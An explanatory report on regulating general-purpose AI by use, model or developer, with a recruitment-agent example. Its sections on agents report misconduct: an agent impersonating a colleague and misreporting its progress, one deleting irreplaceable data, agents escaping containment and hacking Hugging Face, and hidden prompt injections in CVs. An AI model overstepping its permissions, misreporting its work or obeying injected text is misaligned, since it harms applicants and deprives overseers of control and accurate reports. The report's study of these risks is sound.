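# Regulating AI by use: how to classify and oversee different deployments of the same general-purpose model

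## Models, systems, agents and the law that classifies them

Use-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) ties legal duties to what an AI system is for. Under such rules, software that sorts job applications carries heavier duties than software that summarises documents, because a sorting error can keep someone from getting a job. This method suits programs that do one thing, but it is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which can do both of these tasks and many others. A company can also set up the same model either to answer one request at a time or to work towards a goal through a long series of actions with little supervision. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI mainly by use but has separate rules for general-purpose models.

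### From model to agent

A model is the part of an AI product that comes out of training. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the architecture that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and go into many products. The legal definition, in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such a model on its own as a "stateless inference engine", meaning that nothing carries over from one run to the next unless other software stores it and feeds it back in.

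An AI system is a model together with the interface, instructions, tools and other software that make it usable. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around a GPT model. Under *Recital 97* of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

It can be hard to tell whether a given part of a product belongs to the model or the system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which define a model only by its relation to a system. They assign a part to the model if it consists of trained parameters, and they include the architecture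 because parameters cannot compute anything without it. By this test, a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator writes for the model) belongs to the system, as does a database that the system searches for material to give the model. A fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to the original ones, belongs to the model.

Where the line between model and system falls can determine whether a remedy fixes the problem. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosure mechanisms. This changed the system, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may still have been embedded in the model.

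A scaffold is the software that calls a model repeatedly, passes it results and lets it use tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the word only for the tools, memory and other modules, and calls the software that runs the loop a "harness". The survey of agentic systems uses "scaffold" for both. It describes an agent at any moment by the model's parameters, θ, and the scaffold, Σ, which jointly determine how the agent behaves, so changing Σ produces a different agent even if θ stays the same.

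An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, with limited human direction between them. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Chess engines and self-driving cars have loops too, but loops built around a general-purpose model are newer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used products of roughly this type. They differ in autonomy, which is how much a system does between one human decision and the next.

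### Two deployments of one model

Suppose that a software company buys access to one general-purpose model and builds two products on it.

Deployment A returns a 200-word summary of any document a user uploads. It has no tools and no memory. The user reads the summary and decides what, if anything, to do with it.

Deployment B receives the instruction "fill the vacant analyst post". It has a mailbox, a calendar, an applicant database and a web browser. Filling a post involves many smaller choices, such as which applicants get a reply, whose background to look up and who gets an interview slot. Unless the employer has arranged otherwise, the software makes these choices in sequence, and each one limits the options for the next.

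The two products have identical parameters and differ only at the system level, in the instruction, the tools, the memory and the loop.

### Four levels of risk

Risk-based regulation scales duties to the harm a product might do. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

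The Act's highest level, unacceptable risk, covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the Act's strictest duties. The Commission's examples include exam scoring, credit scoring, safety components in robot-assisted surgery, and CV-sorting software for recruitment. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. The lowest level, minimal risk, brings no specific obligations. The Commission considers that most AI systems pose limited risk or none.

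Whether a system is high-risk depends, roughly, on its role in a regulated product or on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. The power of the underlying model is not a factor. Deployment B is therefore close to a listed use from the start, while Deployment A, which is sold as a plain summariser, is not.

### How models got their own chapter

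The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law for the single market, with duties that depended on how a system was applied. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that legislators were already deep in negotiation when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and had not expected it. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The legislators' difficulty was as much one of logic as of timing, because a general-purpose system has, by definition, no specific purpose to which a risk category could attach.

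The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first to take full account of the new systems. Its drafters wanted developers to test and document models early, so that they would find flaws such as a language bias regardless of the model's eventual application. The draft also gave more weight to fundamental rights, which several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted in the autumn. General-purpose AI was among the most disputed points. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, and the Parliament approved the text the following March by 523 votes to 46.

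This led to a second set of rules alongside the first. Chapters II to IV of the Act cover AI systems (bans, high-risk systems, transparency). Chapter V covers general-purpose models and puts duties on their providers, with further duties for the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk. Under *Recital 97*, the model rules continue to apply once a model is part of a system. Deployments A and B therefore use the same regulated model, whatever level of risk each has as a system. Gstrein and colleagues call the result a hybrid that is still mostly concerned with product safety and standards.

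### What applies now and what was postponed

The Act's rules start to apply in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has these main dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these, of the bans and of the rules for general-purpose models |
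| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for older systems to mark synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

In December 2026, the Act's bans, transparency duties and duties on model providers apply, but the duties for high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act, do not.

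Under the original timetable, every rule would have applied by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved the dates for the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July, three days after its publication, which the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Its preamble attributes the heavy burden on companies to delays in the technical standards that set out how providers can comply and in the national bodies that oversee and assess providers. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

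The amendment also affects products already in use. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its rules apply is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could start using Deployment B today without meeting the high-risk duties, and could continue after December 2027 as long as the design did not change significantly. An agent may lose this exemption if its builder keeps adding tools, because the additions could amount to a significant design change.

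### Providers and deployers

The Act divides most of its duties between two roles. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

Deployment B may involve a chain of three organisations. The developer that trained the model is the model's provider. The software company that built the agent is the system's provider. It is also a "downstream provider", the Article 3 term for a firm that integrates a model in this way, whether the model is its own or someone else's. The employer with the vacancy is the deployer. The applicants are neither providers nor deployers, although the Act also applies to "affected persons" in the Union.

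One company can hold several roles. A developer that sells a recruitment agent built on its own model is the provider of both the model and the agent, and has both sets of duties. If it also uses the agent to hire its own staff, it is a deployer too. Someone who uses Deployment A at home to shorten a newspaper article is not a deployer. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the system's output inside it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change the definitions of provider and deployer.

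### Where agents fit

The European Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site, that agents are "not a separate category of AI" and that the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface, which makes it a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply to it. The Commission singles out the bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, the transparency duties for agents that deal with people or generate content, and the duties for high-risk agents, once they apply. A model's autonomy and tool use can also count towards a finding of systemic risk.

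This is hard to fault as a reading of the definitions. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs which can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as one element of that definition. Deployment B plainly fits the definition, but so does Deployment A, and the definition contains no scale that would distinguish them. The 2026 amendment added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the law, in a list of codes that records which types of system an assessment body may certify. The list puts agents under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

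Critics accept that the Act covers agents but doubt that its duties suit them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that most agents are AI systems, though not necessarily high-risk ones. They argue that the Act, written before agents came into wide use, rests on three assumptions: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each human actor has a clear role. At least the first two are harder to defend for Deployment B, because a web browser gives it access to material and services that its provider never examined. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares (2026) interviewed for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, similarly calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when something enters the market or goes into service.

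The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members of the AI Act's advisory body met on 16 November 2026 and discussed agents as one of two possible topics for their advice to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for the Act.

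## Deciding whether rules attach to the use, the model or the developer

Before writing any duties, a lawmaker has to decide what will trigger them. Use-based regulation depends on what a system is for. Model-based regulation depends on a property of the model, such as its capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it. Entity-based regulation depends on a property of the company that develops the model, such as how much it spends. The duties don't have to concern the same thing as the trigger. For example, a law can select companies by the size of their models and require them to protect whistleblowers.

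A use-based law can set different rules for Deployments A and B, the summariser and the recruitment agent, but a purely model-based law cannot, because both products contain the same model. An entity-based law applies to the developer that trained the model and may put no duty on the software company that built the two products or on the employer.

### What use-based rules assume

The case for use-based rules rests on four premises:

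- The harm depends mainly on the context in which people use the system.
- Regulators, or at least the companies involved, can observe that context.
- The context stays the same for long enough to classify it.
- Someone in that context can carry out the duties.

Software that only sorts CVs satisfies all four conditions. A wrong score can lose an applicant a job, whereas the same method would do little harm sorting holiday photographs. The seller advertises the software for recruitment, so its purpose is known, and that purpose will be the same next year. The employer can check a sample of the rejected applications.

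Rules of this kind can also continue to apply as technology changes. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still governs how AI tools handle patient data. HIPAA's duties concern the data, so they apply even when the software changes.

Much of the harm from general-purpose models still depends on context. An error in the summary of a medical record matters more than one in the summary of a film review. It is harder to argue that anyone can observe every context. Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count the end uses of a system like ChatGPT. In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he compared regulating them one by one to a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least for the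 more extreme risks. A use-based law does not need a complete count, since it can list the uses that worry legislators and leave the rest alone, as the EU AI Act does. But such a list covers only the uses its drafters thought of.

Agents also make the context of use less stable. Within an hour, Deployment B may book a meeting room, look up an applicant's background and rank a shortlist. Only some of these steps would concern a regulator.

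Finally, the people using a system may be unable to carry out the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a tendency to deceive people may arise during a model's training. Users have little ability to detect it. It would make little sense to put the duty on users whom the system was trying to defraud or blackmail.

### Which rules cost more

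Advocates of use-based rules often argue that such rules cost innovators less. Perault (2025) makes this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Perault argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to complicated rules on model development, while startups cannot. The paper also compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how manufacturers make hammers. Similarly, Perault argues, legislators put no duties on the protocols beneath the internet, such as TCP/IP, and held developers and users responsible for what they did with them. Existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade already apply when someone uses AI, though prosecutors may need technical training to enforce them.

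Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology startups, so it has a financial interest in keeping duties off model development. The hammer comparison is also weak for agents, because Deployment B chooses many of its own steps, while a hammer does nothing until someone swings it. A model's developer can also test for dangerous abilities before anyone else has access, which gives it knowledge that later users lack. The concern about startups is more persuasive, but a high threshold can address it. As amended, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on large models, covered only models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train.

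Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules can be the more expensive kind, because they apply to far more people. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to services or opportunities, including jobs. The bill exempted small businesses that used AI, but it defined a decision broadly enough to include minor choices that led to a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company might therefore have needed an impact assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Asking a language model to help draft the job description could also have required one.

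On that reading, even Deployment A could trigger the paperwork if a recruiter used it to shorten a CV. This is a strong objection to HB 1709, but it depends on how the bill defined a decision, and a narrower definition would remove much of the burden. Another remedy is to scale the duties to the risk of each use. In IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, deVadoss argued for regulating AI by use and proposed a set of tiers. The EU AI Act's four levels of risk follow the same principle. Tiers spare harmless uses most of the burden, but someone still has to assign each use to a tier, and the right tier for a general-purpose assistant may change with the user's next request.

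### Testing capabilities or watching behaviour

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, rejects regulating AI by use case, an approach it attributes to Nvidia and IBM. In an undated summary that uses GPT-4 as its example, it accepts that such rules worked when nearly every AI system did one narrow job. It argues that sector regulators cannot handle the risks of general-purpose models: misuse across many fields at once, unusually fast progress, and systems that evade human control. It proposes a central regulator that would sort models into tiers by indicators of their capabilities, with heavier duties for more capable models.

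Events since then support part of this argument. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. An aviation or medical regulator would not necessarily have had authority over the systems involved.

But capability tiers require a reliable way to measure capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that results depend on how much computation an agent may use during a test. Its paper *More compute, more capability* (2026) raised the usual limits, which changed both the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A model could therefore be placed in a low tier because the regulator tested it with little computation, then perform much better for a customer who pays for longer runs. Ball and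 Ramakrishnan point out that triggers based on dangerous properties also give developers a reason not to look for those properties, although the public relies heavily on developers to find them.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to sorting systems in advance. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), he argues that everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes acts rather than locking people up as a precaution. To certify an AI system before release, a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. This objection applies both to capability tests and to the EU's assessments of high-risk systems, which start from an intended purpose. Stoica would keep testing before release as a minimum and add continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in practice.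 Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly would get some legal protection.

Counting autonomy would put more duties on Deployment B than on Deployment A, even though they share a model. A compute threshold or a capability tier would not make that distinction. The comparison with prison is less convincing, because testing a model before release is closer to a driving test, and Stoica accepts that society demands basic qualifications from drivers and doctors. Watching behaviour also works best for harms that are small enough to correct after the first few cases. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, even the first case may do unacceptable harm. Stoica is a co-founder of several technology companies, including Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes and could benefit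 from a requirement for continuous evaluation.

### Regulating conduct

Perault's argument is partly about conduct rather than use, since a rule that makes fraud illegal with or without AI attaches to the act. Dean Ball drew this distinction in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (May 2024). He describes use-based rules as regulating AI separately in settings such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies, and conduct-based rules as prohibiting acts such as theft and fraud regardless of the technology. Under the conduct-based approach, legislators would update existing laws that are too burdensome or fail to anticipate a new crime.

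Ball's example is emotion recognition. During OpenAI's launch demonstration, a researcher turned on a phone camera and the model guessed how he was feeling when he asked it to. The EU AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball asked whether this made ChatGPT unlawful in European schools and offices. A person may legally read an emotion from someone's face, and Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid software from doing the same.

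The wording of the ban partly settles the question about ChatGPT. It refers to systems put into service "for this specific purpose" and to using a system in this way. An office can keep ChatGPT, but an employer who uses it to read the faces of staff risks breaking the law. Ball is right that a manager can do the same by looking, but software can watch every employee all day and keep a record, so a legislator may reasonably treat it as a different practice.

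Conduct-based rules work well when there is an identifiable wrongdoer. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC ban on fake product reviews* praises a US ban on fake reviews because it doesn't place obligations on the makers of AI models. A model can hardly distinguish a customer who wants help with an honest review from a spammer who wants a fake one. Responsibility is less clear when the model acts as an agent. Fraud, for instance, usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and the employer may not know what Deployment B has told an applicant.

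A commenter on Ball's post, apparently the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, agrees that rules on conduct are better than the EU's rules on use, but says conduct rules do not replace compute thresholds. Those thresholds identify frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced models, for oversight.

### Training compute as a threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

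6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and this model would be well above that threshold. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶, and the model would be just below it.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, even if no one has agreed on a test for how dangerous a model is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends its use on the grounds that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and that many capabilities, such as automated hacking, can also do harm. It recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

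A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

A training-compute threshold can also miss powerful models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering and performed better when it had more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute also excludes the computation an agent uses while it works,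 so many small models running in parallel could stay below a threshold that a single large model would meet.

It is not even clear which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or used in failed runs that the developer has to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, it is also unclear whether all its later use counts as training. They think regulators could answer such questions, but that states might answer them differently and developers might arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

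### What Anthropic's figures mean for the thresholds

In December 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, gave evidence that the higher threshold misses frontier models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported the training figure. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification on Twitter that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The low figure therefore can't be explained by Anthropic leaving out that stage.

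A model below 10²⁶ does not meet California's test, but this does not exempt Anthropic, because the law applies to any developer that trains at least one model above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" implies that some of Anthropic's models may exceed it. A commenter on the forum post guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, do.

The statement is less relevant to the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be under California's threshold but over the EU's. Kaplan's figure is not enough to determine how many Claude models, if any, fall below both.

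Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on outside estimates could therefore regulate models that are below the threshold, and it would need the developer's records to be sure which models are above it.

Replacing compute with another number may not solve the problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would commit to staying below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the exchange of data but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss would therefore miss much of what makes an agent capable.

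### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by regulating large developers as companies. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the amount as an example, and legislators could choose another figure or count only spending on compute.

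They compare AI developers to banks. US law regulates medicines largely product by product, because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory. A financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it fails to manage its risks, so many of the rules apply to the bank. An AI service used by millions of people also depends on what its developer does every day, such as how it responds to new ways to trick the model.

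Rules for the whole developer can cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models secure. A developer might use a model internally to trade on financial markets without releasing it. Two models could also be riskier together than apart, if one is a capable agent and the other contains the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

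Entity-based rules also make it less important to decide when a developer has created a new model. Under a model-based law, a company that fine-tunes an old model or gives it a new scaffold needs to know whether this counts as a new release. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have large developers report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found and the tests they used. Developers would also have to report any decision likely to increase capability or risk by a large amount, whether they called the result a new model or an update.

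A company could try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few firms at the frontier. If dangerous capabilities spread to many companies that spend far less than $1 billion, an entity-based law would not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good solution to this problem.

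A spending test would have avoided the difficulty with Anthropic's figures, since it covers a big developer however little compute each model takes. It would do less for the applicants in Deployment B. The model's developer might have to disclose that its models can act autonomously, but nobody would have to check whether the recruitment agent ranks people fairly. Ball and Ramakrishnan want entity-based rules to be the main approach for frontier risks, but they accept that some rules on use may still be necessary. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would probably cover.

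### US law in 2026

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that have passed laws on frontier AI (California, New York and Illinois) and describes the laws' common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). It combines a threshold for the model with one for the developer. According to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*, the law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional transparency duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a similar combination of a model-based trigger and company-wide duties as a possible step towards fully entity-based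 rules.

California's AI safety law may not have required much change from the largest companies. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of it codifies what those companies already claimed to do. Singer and colleagues see the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and public bodies checking the claims. They treat which companies to cover as a question California still has to work out.

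New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such audits, and describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites as signs of a growing consensus on published safety frameworks.

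A law that covers the right developers can still miss an incident if its reporting duty has a separate threshold. California's SB 53 missed one this way in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, said that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

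Federal law could still replace these state rules. In May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an executive order that would have increased oversight of AI. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws. It would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In November, Singer and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with how to regulate advanced AI.

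A legislature can combine the three targets, as the EU does with uses and models and California does with models and developers. Each target has its own gaps and requires different information:

| Target | What it catches | What it misses | Who bears the cost | What a regulator must be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Harm in a known setting, such as unfair treatment of job applicants | Uses that legislators did not foresee; dangerous tendencies that arise in training | Companies that build or use AI systems, including many small ones | What each system is for and how people actually use it |
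| Model | Models above a compute or capability threshold, whatever their use | Capable models below the threshold; abilities that come from tools or longer running time | Model developers, including more small ones over time if a compute threshold stays fixed | Training records or reliable test results |
| Developer | Weak security, risky internal use and dangerous combinations of models at large developers | Smaller developers; harmful uses by other companies | A few large companies | Spending or revenue, and the company's internal safety practices |

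## Describing what an agent scaffold adds and grading its autonomy

Deployments A and B share a model, so a regulator who wants different rules for them has to look at the scaffold and at how much of the work the employer leaves to the software. The regulator can describe both in fairly plain terms by following what the software does step by step.

### The agent loop

A language model can only produce text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe this as an ordinary programming loop. The software asks the model for text, treats part of the text as a command, runs the command, adds the result to the model's next input and starts again, until it reaches a stopping condition. In Deployment B, the loop might go as follows:

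1. The agent receives a goal. The employer types "fill the vacant analyst post", and the scaffold adds its standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a plan, such as collecting the applications, ranking them and arranging interviews.
3. The model calls a tool by writing a command in a fixed format, for example to search the mailbox. The scaffold runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the emails it found to the model's next input, and the model reads them.
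5. The model revises the plan. If only three people have applied, it may decide to advertise the post again.
6. The scaffold repeats steps 3 to 5, perhaps hundreds of times.
7. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished, when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost, or when a person interrupts it.

Deployment A makes a single pass. The document goes in, the summary comes out, and the software waits for the next user.

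*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that distinguish agents from other AI systems. Agents break a goal into tasks, use outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things outside themselves and adjust to the results. Deployment B has all five features and Deployment A has none.

### One application in both products

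Suppose an applicant's CV shows five years of relevant experience, and in both products the model misreads this as two.

In Deployment A, a recruiter uploads the CV and gets a summary that mentions two years of experience. The recruiter may notice the mistake, or may trust the summary and turn the applicant down, but a person sees the output before it has any effect.

In Deployment B, the agent opens the applicant's email and enters "2 years" in the database. The advertisement asked for three, so the agent moves her to the rejected list, sends a polite refusal and offers her interview slot to someone else. The first person to see the result may be the applicant, who cannot tell what caused it. If the employer has to approve refusals, someone sees the decision first, but that person may see only a list of names with "2 years" beside hers, and would have to open the CV to find the mistake.

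Gardhouse and colleagues argue that much existing regulation is based on the assumption that a human user always stands between an AI system and its impact, and that agents break this assumption. It holds for Deployment A, but in Deployment B it holds only where the employer has added an approval step.

### Subgoals, permissions and prompt injection

Because an agent chooses its own intermediate goals, it can do things that nobody asked for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run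 ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied anything and the account still had the new name.

The agent could rename an account only because it had an administrator's permissions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Deployment B could misreport an applicant's record with read-only access to the database, but it could corrupt the record only if it also had permission to edit.

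An agent with powerful permissions can make permanent mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. The agent then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as a success.

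An agent also reads a lot of text that its user never sees. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and does not always distinguish between them. Someone who controls part of the material can exploit this by writing instructions into it, a technique called prompt injection. For example, an applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling any AI system that reads it to rank the applicant first.

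Such a sentence could produce a misleading summary in Deployment A or change the ranking in Deployment B. Because the agent in Deployment B has a mailbox, a different sentence might get it to forward other people's applications. IMDA considers agents with access to the open web more exposed than those that only read an internal database maintained by trusted staff. It suggests taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted text can take through the system.

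### How errors compound

Each step in a long task is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that it gets all t steps right is pᵗ. For a task of 50 steps:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

An agent that is 99% reliable per step therefore completes about 61% of such tasks without a mistake, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes about 95%. Deployment A, the summariser, takes only one step, so the same improvement raises its success rate by less than one percentage point.

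Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length of task, H, at which the success rate falls to a chosen level, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable and about 693 steps when each is 99.9% reliable. A small improvement in the model can therefore make an agent usable for tasks ten times as long, even with the same scaffold. A regulator who assessed the agent on short tasks might need to reassess it after a routine model upgrade.

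The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only to illustrate the point, and none of them holds for real agents.

Agents sometimes recover from their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. The agents still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Software engineering agents often recovered because their environment gave them useful feedback. Computer-use agents were more likely to notice a mistake but remain stuck. A recruitment agent may get very little feedback, because a wrongly rejected applicant who says nothing looks the same as a correctly rejected one.

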